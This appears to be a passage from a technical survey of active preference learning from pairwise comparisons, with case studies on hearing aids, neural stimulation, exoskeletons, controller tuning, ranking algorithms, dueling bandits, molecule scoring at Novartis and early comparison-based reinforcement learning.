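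In the treble example, expected improvement is 0.43 at +3 dB, 0.28 at −3 dB and 0.15 at −12 dB, so the learner would try +3 dB next. A learner meant to estimate the whole function might instead try the most uncertain setting, −3 dB, which lies between a setting the listener liked and one they liked less. That setting is less likely than +3 dB to be the best.

The formula treats the value of the best setting so far as known, when it is only an estimate. As a result, it gives 0 dB, the best setting so far, a score of 0.38, even though a setting can't improve on itself. Nielsen's *Systems for Personalization of Hearing Instruments* (2015) uses an extended version that treats the values of both settings as uncertain.

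Brochu and colleagues first tested their method on mathematical functions with two, four and six dimensions, allowing 50 questions each time. They report that expected improvement beat choosing the most uncertain setting on all three. In two dimensions it did better after 20 questions than the alternative did after 50. (A caption in the paper describes the alternative as random choice instead, so it is unclear what the simulations compared.)

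In six dimensions neither method came close to the best setting. The function had three peaks along each dimension, so it had 9 peaks in two dimensions, 81 in four and 729 in six. With fifty questions, a method can show at most 100 settings, so neither could visit most of the peaks. The function was also a sum of six one-dimensional functions, so a learner that knew this could have tuned each dimension separately. Some hearing-aid researchers assume such a sum and learn each frequency band on its own.

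In the test with people, five participants each tried to find a target picture among 38 materials by repeatedly clicking on whichever of two pictures looked more like it. One picture in each pair was the program's current best guess. The program chose the other by one of three methods, including a random baseline, and neither the participants nor the experimenter knew which it was using. Each method had 50 trials.

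| How the program chose the new picture | Average clicks to find the target | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 8.56 | 5.23 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 17.87 | 8.60 |
| Random, spread evenly over the dials | 18.40 | 7.87 |

Expected improvement halved the number of clicks, a difference far too large to be chance. Choosing the most uncertain picture is also a form of active learning, but it was hardly better than choosing at random. Brochu and colleagues suspect that it kept picking materials from the corners of the space, which give little information about the rest. Someone leafing through the 38 pictures would view 19.5 on average to find the target. So active learning helped here only when the way of choosing pictures suited the purpose of the questions.

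The task was easier than a real design job in one respect, because participants could see the target. An artist's idea of the right material may be vaguer and may change as the artist sees the options.

### Hearing aids in everyday use

Hearing researchers have used paired comparisons for nearly half a century, according to *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification*. Clinics rarely do, because comparisons take time. Instead, the wearer usually tries to describe what sounds wrong, and the audiologist tries to work out which setting to change. *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners* cites a survey of 251 audiologists in which 58% used the manufacturer's default for noise reduction and 38% relied on their own expertise.

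Nielsen's thesis, a joint project with the Danish manufacturer Widex, used a Gaussian process to skip that conversation. In his experiments with up to four dials, the system took 10 to 20 rounds of questions to find a setting that the individual wearer significantly preferred. Widex then put the approach into a smartphone app called SoundSense Learn, which wearers use wherever the sound bothers them.

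Balling, Mølgaard and colleagues (2021), who work for Widex and its parent company, describe the app and its tests in *The Collaboration between Hearing Aid Users and Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Sound*. The app has dials for bass, middle and treble with 13 positions each, which makes 2,197 settings and about 2.4 million pairs. The wearer hears two settings and indicates how strongly they prefer one, which provides more information than simply choosing one. The app picks new settings by expected improvement and stops after 24 comparisons, or earlier if the remaining expected improvement is small across all the settings.

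In an early laboratory test with music, eight of ten people significantly preferred the setting they reached to their hearing aid's normal one, without knowing which was which. The app never settled on a setting for the other two, which Balling and colleagues attribute to a lack of consistent preferences. In two later blind studies, people rated their own settings higher for sound quality, but significantly higher for comfort in only one of the studies. Speech clarity did not differ significantly in either study, which limits the benefit, since understanding speech is a main reason for wearing a hearing aid.

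Balling and colleagues also plot 20,000 settings that users saved in 2020, and take their scatter across the whole range of the three dials as confirmation that people want different things in different places. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the settings would also be scattered if the app often stopped at more or less arbitrary ones.

None of these tests included a baseline with randomly chosen questions. They compared the final setting with the normal one, which shows that asking users for comparisons can lead to a better sound, but not that the app chose its questions well. Random questions with the same model might also have led to good settings. In the materials study, random questions did lead people to the target, but more slowly.

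*Personalization of Hearing Aid Fitting Based on Adaptive Dynamic Range Optimization* uses a different method but has the same gap. Ten people trained the system for five frequency bands, and on average they preferred the result about ten times as often as the standard fitting. The effect is large, but it doesn't show which questions are worth asking.

### One setting a day

Comparisons take much longer when a person needs hours to judge a setting. In *Optimization of Spinal Cord Stimulation Using Bayesian Preference Learning and Its Validation*, Zhao, Ahmadi and colleagues (2021) worked with five people whose spinal injuries had left them with no voluntary movement below the injury. Each had an implant with 16 electrodes that stimulates the spinal cord and can restore some movement. Trillions of settings are possible, so the researchers fixed the pattern of electrodes early on and used comparisons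 to choose the frequency and width of the pulses. The patients controlled the strength themselves.

The patients used one setting a day at home, and each evening said whether it was better or worse than the previous day's. They could also compare it with other settings from the same month. The implant could hold 15 settings, and new ones could be loaded only at a clinic, so the learner had to choose a month's worth at a time. It favoured settings with a high *upper confidence bound*, which is the best guess plus a multiple of the uncertainty. (In the treble example, adding the two rows of the table also selects +3 dB.) A typical month had nine settings for movement. Six were new, and the other three were old favourites, included so that patients did not spend all their time on settings that might not work.

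Choosing a good order for the comparisons also reduced the number of questions. The program scheduled days for comparing the few most promising settings with each other and with all the others, but none for comparing two settings that were both unlikely to be the best.

At the end, the researchers tested the models on 96 new comparisons. The models predicted 62 of the choices correctly, or 65%, where guessing would get half. One patient's model did worse than guessing. Accuracy averaged 72% for comparisons among the four settings each model rated highest. Higher accuracy there is to be expected, because the method searches for the best setting and collects most of its data near it.

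An accuracy of 65% is low given that even the patient with the least data had provided 220 comparisons. Part of the reason may be that patients judged settings over a whole day during training, but on a 30-second leg exercise in the test. Patients may also be inconsistent from day to day, which no model could predict.

Patients moved their legs more powerfully with settings that the models rated higher, but the relation flattened above about 70% of the rating scale. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people also value comfort and precise control, which the trial's measure of movement did not capture. The trial had no group with random or clinician-chosen settings, so we can't tell how much actively choosing the settings contributed.

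*Personalizing Dual-Target Cortical Stimulation with Bayesian Parameter Optimization* reports a similar approach to treating pain after a stroke, with electrodes over two areas of the brain. The patient's pain fell significantly, but the study had only one patient and no control.

### Walking in an exoskeleton

A lower-body exoskeleton is a motorized frame that moves the wearer's legs. Engineers have often tuned such machines to reduce the energy that walking takes, which is measurable but may not be what the wearer cares about. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, asked wearers to compare gaits instead. Their algorithm, CoSpar, also lets the wearer suggest an improvement, such as a longer step, and treats the suggestion as an extra comparison in which the wearer prefers the changed gait to the current one. CoSpar performed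 competitively in simulations, and in experiments with people it consistently found gait settings that wearers preferred.

A gait has many settings, however, and six settings with ten values each allow a million gaits, too many for a learner to evaluate between one walk and the next. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) therefore searched along one line through the space of gaits at a time. A line might contain only ten or so gaits, and the next line can run in a different direction. They tested the method, LineCoSpar, in simulations and with people. Users' preferences corresponded to objective measures of how dynamic the gait was, but preference functions differed between users.

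Searching along a line makes the computation manageable without making the person's answers more informative. If reaching the best gait requires changing several settings together, the learner has to either choose, by chance, a line that changes them together or reach that gait in several steps.

Newer work mostly varies this scheme. Taddei, Koppen and colleagues (2026) tuned the four parameters of a standard controller for a powered artificial leg or foot. They tested two versions of the method, on benchmark functions and in trials of the real application. One version searches a fixed grid of settings and the other searches the continuous range. The grid version combines LineCoSpar with an acquisition function called EUBO ("expected utility of the best option"), which picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected value. The same criterion, which comes from work on recommendation,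 picks a fast train and a slow train as the best pair to show an undecided traveller.

*Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) addresses the problem for hip exoskeletons. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) contrasts two ways of starting with a new wearer. One trains a neural network on the preferences of earlier wearers, which requires extensive data collection. The other, which the paper adopts, fits a Gaussian process to the new wearer's answers alone. Results from consumer surveys suggest that this choice also affects how much active questions help, since they helped most when the learner had no data from other people.

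### When the best setting is not enough

Some researchers do want the whole function. In the 2021 ROIAL ("region of interest active learning") study, three non-disabled people walked in an exoskeleton, and an algorithm learned how each of them valued gaits that varied in four settings. The purpose was to understand what makes walking comfortable, and one favourite gait per person would reveal little about that. Learning the whole function would normally mean asking about terrible gaits as well, which can be unsafe in an exoskeleton. The researchers therefore limited the questions to gaits that each person was likely to find acceptable. Participants compared gaits and also sorted them into a few ordered categories, which helped the algorithm find the edge of the acceptable region.

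This compromise matters for reward functions. A hearing aid can use the best setting as it is, and it makes no difference if the model is wrong about the others. A car will meet traffic that none of the clips showed, so it needs a function that can rank whatever trajectories are possible there. Learning a reward function is therefore closer to the harder of the two tasks, although the learner still doesn't need to know exactly how bad every crash is. (Researchers have also applied Gaussian processes to rewards, using the features of a trajectory in place of dials, as in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022).)

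### Engineers who tune controllers

The software that steers a car or moves a robot arm also has adjustable settings, such as how sharply it corrects an error. Engineers often tune these by watching the machine and judging whether it behaves better after each change. Writing a formula for "better" can be hard because it may combine speed, smoothness and safety in proportions the engineer has never stated.

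Alberto Bemporad and Dario Piga developed a method called GLISp for such problems. Instead of a Gaussian process, it fits a smooth function that scores the winner of each comparison above the loser. It picks the next setting by balancing a good predicted score against distance from the settings already tried, and the engineer compares that setting with the best so far. Distance takes the place of uncertainty and is simpler to compute, but it is not a probability, so the learner can't use it to estimate how likely a setting is to be an improvement. With a colleague, they used GLISp to calibrate controllers that plan a short way ahead, including one for a simulated self-driving car.

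Comparisons need not be the only source of information. An instrument can measure how far a robot strays from its path, while only a person can say whether the motion looks right. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) combines both kinds of data in one model. With measurements alone, the posterior of a Gaussian process is exactly normal and easy to calculate. Adding comparisons destroys this property, so the method draws random samples from the posterior instead. (Researchers in 2026 also tested an answer model that takes account of people's confidence on the tuning of controllers.)

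Tuning a controller closely resembles learning a reward function, because in both cases a person watches two pieces of behaviour and picks one. In tuning, however, the learner records the answer as a preference between controller settings, so it needs no features to describe the behaviour, and the person can judge the motion by anything they notice. The disadvantage is that the result is specific to one machine and one task. If engineers fit a heavier arm, the same settings produce a different motion, and the old answers may no longer apply.

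## Ranking a fixed list, from 2009

Many preference problems start with a fixed list, such as 1,000 proposals from residents that a town has to rank. In controller tuning, by contrast, an engineer can always try a setting between two others. A fixed list has a finite number of possible orders, which makes it possible to prove how many comparison queries a learner needs to find the right one.

A list of 1,000 items contains 499,500 pairs. A learner that asks about pairs at random needs nearly all of them to find the exact order, even if the person never makes a mistake. If it hasn't asked about the items in 500th and 501st place, it can't work out their order from other answers, because every other item is either above both or below both. To have a 50% chance of covering all 999 pairs of adjacent items, the learner has to ask about 99.93% of the pairs.

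Sorting takes far fewer questions. The learner builds the ranking one item at a time, comparing each new item with the one in the middle of the ranking so far, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. Ten questions are enough to place the last of the 1,000 items, so the whole list takes fewer than 10,000. No method can do much better without further assumptions, because telling apart the 1,000! possible orders takes at least 8,530 two-way answers, which is still far more than most people would give.

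### Using what the items have in common

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, reduced this number by assuming that the items are points in a space with few dimensions. The learner knows where the items are. The person has an ideal point somewhere in the same space and always prefers the item closer to it. (This includes the weighted sums used for train tickets, which correspond to an ideal point very far away.)

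Suppose the items are 1,000 cups of tea that differ only in how much sugar they contain. If someone prefers a tea with 4 grams to one with 10, their ideal is below the midpoint of 7 grams. The midpoints of the 499,500 pairs divide the scale into 499,501 intervals if no two coincide. Everyone whose ideal is in the same interval ranks the teas in the same order. The learner can find someone's interval in 19 questions by repeatedly halving the set of possible intervals.

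If the teas also differ in strength, each comparison shows which side of a line the person's ideal is on, and the lines cut the plane into cells. With more dimensions the lines become flat boundaries, but each cell still corresponds to one ranking. For n items in d dimensions, the number of cells is about

$$\frac{n^{2d}}{2^d\, d!}$$

For 1,000 items in five dimensions this is about 2.6 × 10²⁶, whereas 1,000! has more than 2,500 digits. Since each answer provides at most one bit, the logarithm of the number of rankings gives the fewest questions that could be enough:

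| | 1,000 items | 1,000,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 19 | 39 |
| Two dimensions | 37 | 77 |
| Five dimensions | 88 | 188 |
| No known structure | 8,530 | 18.5 million |

Jamieson and Nowak say their method needs slightly more than d log n questions on average, but this formula is correct only up to a constant factor. For five dimensions and 1,000 items, d log₂ n is about 50, while the true number can't be below 88.

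The method adds the items in random order and goes through the comparisons between each new item and the earlier ones, skipping any whose answer already follows from earlier answers. PAPRIKA also skips such comparisons. The method doesn't look for the most informative question. A question is worth asking only if its boundary cuts through the cell that contains the person's ideal point. Once the learner has ranked k items, that cell is so small that the chance of a new boundary cutting it is about 2d/k², up to a constant. With 100 items ranked in five dimensions, the chance is about one in a thousand. The next item has 100 possible comparisons, so the learner asks only about a tenth of a question on average to place it.

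In simulations with 100 items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the method never needed more than twice the minimum number of questions. But this is an average-case result, and with two or more dimensions, an unlucky arrangement of n items can require at least n − 1 questions, or 999 for a list of 1,000.

Random questions are extremely inefficient even when the learner knows the items' positions. In five dimensions, each cell has at least five boundaries, and the learner can be sure of the ranking only after asking about all of them. To have a 50% chance of covering them all, it must ask at least 435,000 random questions.

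The gap between 88 and 435,000 depends on requiring the exact order, even among items the person likes almost equally. Jamieson and Nowak also show that if a learner correctly ranks m randomly chosen items, any ranking of the full list that fits that order will have only about d/m² of its pairs in the wrong order, up to a constant. With m = 100 of the 1,000 items, this is about 0.05%. A fixed survey could rank those 100 items by asking about all 4,950 pairs, while an active learner would need at least 55 questions. Active choice still helps a great deal, but it reduces the number of questions by a factor of less than a hundred instead of several thousand.

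### When the answers contradict each other

Asking a question several times and taking the majority answer works if the answers are independent, as when different people vote. But one person may repeat the same mistake. Jamieson and Nowak therefore also proposed a method that decides between A and B by asking the person to compare each with other items. If the person prefers A to C and C to B, that counts as a vote for A.

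They tested this version on people's judgments of how similar 100 audio signals were, ranking the signals by their similarity to each one in turn. With the signals placed in two dimensions, the method used 14.5% of the comparisons and got 31% of the pairs wrong. The two-dimensional model disagreed with 23% of the judgments, so asking fewer questions accounted for only eight percentage points of the error, and the rest came from the model or from inconsistent judgments. In three dimensions, the method used 18.5% of the comparisons and got 29% wrong, compared with 21% for the model.

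Ailon (2012), in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, made no assumption about the positions of the items or the consistency of the answers. If a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, every possible order contradicts at least one answer. The aim is then to find an order that contradicts as few as possible. Ailon's algorithm comes within a fraction ε of the best possible order, using on the order of

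$$\varepsilon^{-6}\, n \log^5 n$$

answers. If the best order of 1,000 items contradicts 10,000 of the 499,500 possible answers, for example, then with ε = 0.1 the algorithm's order contradicts at most 11,000. The guarantee includes answers that the learner never asked for, although the algorithm has some chance of failing.

The algorithm starts with a rough sort and improves it by moving single items, estimating the benefit of each move from a small sample of comparisons. It also splits the list into blocks. When the answers inside a block are so inconsistent that every order contradicts many of them, it stops splitting that block and samples comparisons from it at random. A few extra mistakes there matter little because even the best order would make many.

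On very long lists, the algorithm asks about only a tiny share of the pairs, because the number of answers it needs grows only slightly faster than n, while the number of pairs grows with n². But for 1,000 items, the formula for the number of answers exceeds the number of pairs whatever the value of ε. If the formula's unstated constant is 1 and ε = 0.1, it drops below the number of pairs only when the list reaches tens of trillions of items.

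Often only the top of the list matters. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) studies how to find the best k items from noisy comparisons, scoring each item by its chance of beating another item chosen at random. If the kth and (k+1)th highest scores differ by g, random comparisons require on the order of n log n / g² answers. For 1,000 items and a gap of five percentage points, that is about 2.8 million, including repeated questions. An active learner can need far fewer when most items score well above or below the cut-off for the top k, because it can stop comparing them early. If most scores are close to the cut-off, nearly every item needs many comparisons, and choosing comparisons actively helps little.

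### When a bad question has a cost

A search engine that learns from its users has to show them the results it is testing, so testing bad results gives them a worse search. In a survey, by contrast, asking about a terrible product does no more harm than asking about a good one. Yue and Joachims (2009) formalized the search engine's situation in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. In an ordinary *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees its reward. In *dueling bandits*, the learner picks two options each time and sees only which one wins.

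Here the options are retrieval functions, the formulas that order search results. The search engine mixes the results of two functions on one page and uses the clicks to infer which function the user preferred. Counting clicks on a single ranking would be less reliable, because people tend to click on the top results whether or not they are relevant.

The learner tries to keep its total *regret* low. (Regret here measures how much users lose during learning, not how much a final recommendation could cost them.) If b* is the best function and the learner shows functions a and c in search t, the regret over T searches is

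$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\left(P(b^* \text{ beats } a_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \left(P(b^* \text{ beats } c_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

If 60% of users would prefer the best function to the first one shown and 70% would prefer it to the second, that search adds 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Comparing the best function with itself adds 0 but provides no information, so the learner has to stop experimenting once it is confident enough.

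*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, gives a method for choosing among K functions. The method keeps one function as the current champion and compares it with all the others in turn. It drops any function that clearly loses, and if one clearly beats the champion, that function becomes the new champion. Suppose the best function beats the second best with probability ½ + δ. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/δ² comparisons, each adding about δ to the regret, for a total of about 1/δ. Over all K functions and T searches, the regret is on the order of (K/δ) log T, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

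With ten functions, a δ of 0.05 and a million searches, the formula gives about 2,800. Comparing random pairs throughout would cost at least 90,000. This is a different kind of benefit from the savings in sorting, because users make the same number of searches either way and merely see fewer bad results. (Researchers later used dueling bandits to choose between language models' answers.)

### What depends on the list being finite

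The bounds for sorting and for Ailon's algorithm grow with the number of items, so they provide no useful limit when the options are continuous. The ideal-point method depends less on having a short list. Its hypothesis space is continuous, since the person's ideal point can be anywhere. The finite list divides that space into cells, and the learner can stop once it has identified the cell containing the ideal point. In five dimensions, going from 1,000 items to a million raises the minimum number of questions by only about 100.

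If every point in the space is an option, however, the cells shrink to nothing and no number of answers can identify the exact ranking. The learner can then only locate the ideal point to within some tolerance. Canal, Massimino and colleagues, in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, prove that any method needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) answers to bring its uncertainty below ε. Making the estimate ten times more precise could therefore cost as little as a fixed number of extra questions. But their guarantee for one of their own methods also includes a term that grows roughly with 1/ε, and this term is small only if answers are reliable. In simulations using a set of foods and 40 questions per person, their methods significantly outperformed earlier ones, including one based on Jamieson and Nowak's. A continuous space therefore rules out an exact answer, but noise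 may add more to the number of questions. (Later researchers took up how many answers it takes to learn a linear utility.)

The regret bound for K functions also depends on the list because it requires a gap between the best option and the second best. On a continuous scale, there is always another option almost as good as the best, so the gap is zero and the bound becomes infinite. Yue and Joachims instead assumed that quality varies smoothly and has a single peak. Their learner compares its current function with one a small random step away and moves in that direction if the new one wins. The regret bound then grows with T^(3/4), where T is the number of searches, so halving the bound on average regret per search takes 16 times as many searches. Yue and colleagues point out that engineers can often avoid searching a continuous scale by hand-crafting a few good functions and letting the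 learner choose among them.

### Ranking molecules at Novartis

Chemists looking for a new drug have to decide again and again which molecules are worth making and testing. They rely partly on experience that they find hard to write down as rules. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) asked 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis to compare pairs of molecules and say which one they would follow up in an imagined early search for a drug (*Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*).

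The researchers first checked whether chemists shared a preference that could be learned. In two trial rounds, 9 and then 14 chemists judged the same 200 pairs of molecules, plus 20 repeats. Agreement between chemists was 0.40 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chemists agreed with their own earlier answers at a level of about 0.6. Some complained about pairs in which both molecules were clearly bad, so the researchers filtered out molecules with known problems.

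The remaining pool had 1,831,052 molecules, which form about 1.7 trillion pairs. Sorting them would have taken tens of millions of answers, and the chemists gave just over 5,000 in several months. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to score molecules from their chemical structure, and modeled the chemists' answers with Bradley-Terry. After every 1,000 answers, they drew a large random sample of pairs and selected the ones whose predicted score difference was most uncertain. They limited how many pairs could come from the same groups of similar molecules.

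On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network's accuracy at predicting choices rose from 0.60 after 1,000 answers to more than 0.74 after 5,000, and was still rising at the end. On the answers from the trial rounds, which the network had not trained on, accuracy levelled off at about 0.75 after three batches. The study reports no comparison with randomly chosen pairs, so the improvement may come entirely from having more answers. The missing comparison matters because choosing the most uncertain picture hardly beat random choice in the materials experiment, although the aim there was to find a single favourite.

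The researchers also pooled all the chemists' judgments into a single score. An earlier study, *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, had found that one chemist selected molecular fragments mainly by size and another mainly by polarity. A pooled score can therefore represent an average preference that no individual chemist has.

Novartis uses the score to filter large sets of candidate molecules without a chemist looking at each one. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* used 1,000 of the comparisons to test whether language models' preferences match those of chemists.

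Choung and colleagues also used the score as a target for a program that designs new molecules. The molecules were reasonable at first, but when the program pushed the score beyond the range in the training data, some were odd or chemically invalid. The researchers attribute this to the program exploiting the score in regions where the network had no training examples, and they found it useful to stop the optimization before that point. A program that maximizes the score can generate new molecules that the score wrongly rates highly, whereas a filter only ranks molecules already on a list.

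## First attempts to learn behaviour from comparisons, 2011 to 2016

An engineer who tunes a controller with comparisons adjusts a few settings of a program that already works. From 2011, researchers tried to use comparisons to teach machines a behaviour from scratch. The usual method for this is *reinforcement learning*, in which a machine tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward.

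A reward function written by hand is easy to get wrong, even when its weights seem reasonable. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* (Lepird, 2015) deals with software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In a small test, Lepird gave a weight of 0.99 to avoiding near-collisions and 0.01 to avoiding alerts. With those weights, the search for a good design put too little emphasis on avoiding alerts, and a system that alerts pilots constantly is of little use to them. After an expert compared some of the designs, the estimated weights were 0.508 and 0.492.

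Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, so nobody has to write one, but somebody must be able to do the task. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had in mind swarms of robots, where people know what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do. They can't demonstrate the right behaviour for a single robot, but they can watch two attempts and say which was better.

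### Learning what to do, or what counts as good

A machine can learn either a *policy* or a reward function from comparisons. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, while a reward function scores behaviour without specifying any action.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second can stop in 25 metres. The policy "brake 30 metres before a queue" leaves a gap of 5 metres. A loaded truck that needs 40 metres to stop would hit the queue if it followed the same policy. But a reward function that penalizes gaps of less than 5 metres and braking earlier than necessary still applies to the truck. Under that reward function, the truck should brake 45 metres before the queue.

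A reward function can therefore carry over to new machines and situations, as long as people's priorities stay the same and the features still capture them. But the machine has to find a good policy itself, which takes a simulator or a lot of practice.

Learning a reward function can also let a learner improve on the behaviour it has seen, whereas copying the policy would reproduce its mistakes. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treated inverse reinforcement learning as a way to infer preferences and computed a posterior over them. They report that this can identify preferences accurately even when the observed behaviour is not the best way of satisfying them.

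### Searching for a behaviour with APRIL

APRIL stands for "active preference-learning based reinforcement learning". The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a behaviour.
2. The person says whether it is better than the best one so far.
3. The robot updates its estimate of what the person values and looks for a new policy to demonstrate.

The policy is a small neural network that turns sensor readings into actions. Hearing-aid researchers fitted a Gaussian process to the answers, but that method does not suit the network's weights because it assumes that similar settings produce similar results. A tiny change to one weight can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, which changes everything it does afterwards.

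Akrour and colleagues therefore have the robot search for policies in the space of network weights, but learn the person's preferences in a space that describes behaviour. To avoid relying on expert-designed features, the robot groups similar sensor and motor readings into "sensorimotor states" and records the fraction of its time it spends in each. For example, it might spend 60% of its time moving freely, 30% turning beside a wall and 10% stuck. The value of a behaviour is a weighted sum of these fractions. This amounts to a reward function that gives a fixed reward for each moment in a given state, although the researchers only needed it to be accurate enough to find a good policy.

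The robot cannot work out directly which network weights would produce a given behaviour, so it has to try out candidate policies and observe how they behave before selecting which to show the person. This selection saves the person time, but the robot still has to spend time running the candidates.

APRIL scores the candidates by *expected utility of selection*, the same criterion as EUBO in the work on powered artificial legs, except that one of the two options is always the best behaviour so far:

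$$EUS(x) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max\left(w \cdot u_x,\; w \cdot u_{best}\right)\right]$$

Here u_x lists the fraction of time candidate x spends in each state, u_best does the same for the best behaviour so far, and w lists the weight on each state. Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely, and the best behaviour so far is worth 5 under both. A cautious variation worth 6 under both scores 6. A bold alternative worth 10 under one and 0 under the other scores (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5, because the robot can keep the old behaviour if the person dislikes the new one. So the robot shows the bold alternative, even though it is worth only 5 on average.

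Like expected improvement, the criterion favours questions that might turn up something much better. (The two rank candidates in the same order if expected improvement treats the value of the best option so far as uncertain.)

APRIL uses two sets of weights for each candidate behaviour, one computed as if the person will prefer it and one as if they won't, because averaging over all the weights that fit the person's answers would take too long. If the candidate reaches a state the robot has never been in, the first set gives that state a higher estimated value, which encourages the robot to explore. An earlier version from 2011 used a single set of weights, which gave no credit for reaching new states, so it needed a separate bonus for novelty.

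Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two simulated tasks. In one, an underpowered car had to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. In the other, the learner chose a cancer patient's drug dose each month for a year, balancing tumour size against toxicity. The networks had 37 and 397 weights. A program made the comparisons in place of an expert, choosing, for instance, whichever car reached the top sooner.

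Inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert demonstration, needed an average of seven rounds to find the best policy for the car and two for the cancer treatment. APRIL matched it after 15 comparisons on each task, so about 15 answers replaced one demonstration. Those answers contain at most 15 bits of information, far too few to determine 397 weights, but the learner only had to find one good policy.

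Neither task included a random baseline, but a separate test did. In that test, the learner looked for the best of 1,000 points, each with 10 to 100 features. Random choice caught up with expected utility of selection as the number of features grew.

### Comparing short clips

A person may dislike a long behaviour because of one part of it, a problem that Akrour and colleagues left for later work. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used short clips instead. Both clips in a question started from the same state, and most lasted 10 or 20 time steps.

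Their hypothesis space is a set of policies, and they assume that the person has a target policy θ in mind. The answer model is

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d(B, \theta) - d(A, \theta)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where d(A, θ) is the average distance between clip A and what the target policy would do from the same start. If clip A is at a distance of 1, clip B is at a distance of 2, and σ is 1, the person picks A 84% of the time.

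This measures how closely a clip resembles the target, not how good the clip is. If the person has a slow climb in mind, the model predicts that they will reject a clip of a car that gets up the hill faster in a different way. The learner can therefore imitate the target without learning why it is good.

The questions come from a simulator. The learner draws a starting state and two policies from its posterior, and runs both policies. Wilson and colleagues tried two ways of deciding which pairs to ask about:

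- *Query by disagreement* asks about a pair if the two policies are expected to behave differently enough.
- *Expected belief change* generates many pairs and asks about the one expected to change the posterior most. It took about ten times as long to compute and did slightly better on three of the four tasks.

| Task | Policy parameters | Benefit of choosing the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Drive an underpowered car up a hill | 16 | 50 chosen questions matched more than 500 random ones |
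| Balance a pole on a moving cart | 12 | Large |
| Swing a two-link robot into a handstand | 12 | Slight, because 25 random questions were enough |
| Balance a bicycle | 100 | Slight at most |

The bicycle had by far the most parameters and one of the smallest benefits, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the pattern. How often a random question was useful mattered more. In the car and pole tasks, many different policies behave almost identically, so the two clips in a random pair were hard to tell apart, and later pairs resembled earlier ones. In the bicycle task, the researchers started every clip close to balance, where bad policies were easy to recognize and good ones weren't rare.

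The size of the benefit may also depend on the baseline. The random baseline compared policies drawn from the prior, while both active methods compared policies drawn from the posterior. Part of the gain may therefore come from showing more plausible behaviour rather than from how the learner chose pairs. A program also answered the questions using the same answer model as the learner, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a person judges clips differently from that model.

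### Weighing collisions against alerts

The collision-avoidance software that Lepird worked on already had a reward function, with a large penalty for a near-collision, a small one for alerting the pilot, and dozens of others. It was hard to decide how large each penalty should be, because changing the penalties could affect the software's performance in complicated ways, and testing one set took about 20 minutes on 512 computers.

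*Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Multiobjective Engineering Design Optimization* (Lepird, Owen and Kochenderfer, 2015) also presented the method that the thesis describes. Each design is a complete policy for the software, summarized by twelve measures of safety and usability. The hypothesis space is the set of possible weights on those measures. Comparing designs this way is closer to answering a consumer survey than to watching a robot, but the weights can guide a search through designs that nobody has seen.

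Each question is a pair of designs that the search has already produced, so the engineers could build either one. The learner selects the pair with the highest information gain. The search then continues with the new weights.

Lepird tested ways of choosing questions using 100 made-up designs, three weights and a program in place of the expert. Choosing by information gain gave the most accurate weights, whether or not the program made mistakes. Random questions did better than comparing the current favourite with the design most likely to beat it. Looking for an improvement had worked well in the experiment with pictures of materials, where participants wanted a single picture, but Lepird needed weights that could score designs that did not exist yet.

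For the real software, the engineers showed five of the best designs to aviation authorities, pilot associations and potential vendors, who stated preferences and commented on the designs. The organizations particularly wanted one measure to improve, and its estimated weight rose from 0.05 to 0.23. The weights fell for two measures that were already better than expected. After the search resumed, the three measures that the organizations wanted to improve got better by 3% to 8%.

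Lepird warns that some improvement was likely anyway, because the second search started where the first had ended. The engineers lacked the resources to repeat it with the old weights. The study also provides little evidence about choosing questions actively, since five designs form only ten pairs. With so few questions about twelve weights, the result probably depended heavily on the engineers' initial guesses, which served as the prior.

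### Letting people say "about equal"

When two options seem equally good, people who have to choose answer almost at random. In *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*, Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016) let people say that the options seemed equal, and treated that answer as information about what they wanted.

Their method, CLAUS, learns a cost function, a reward function with the sign reversed. Suppose the left option costs 2 under two hypotheses, while the right option costs 2.1 under the first and 5 under the second. With a logistic answer model, a person forced to choose picks the left option 52% of the time under the first hypothesis and 95% under the second, so choosing left only weakly separates the two. An answer of "about equal" would separate them better, because it would be natural under the first and very unlikely under the second.

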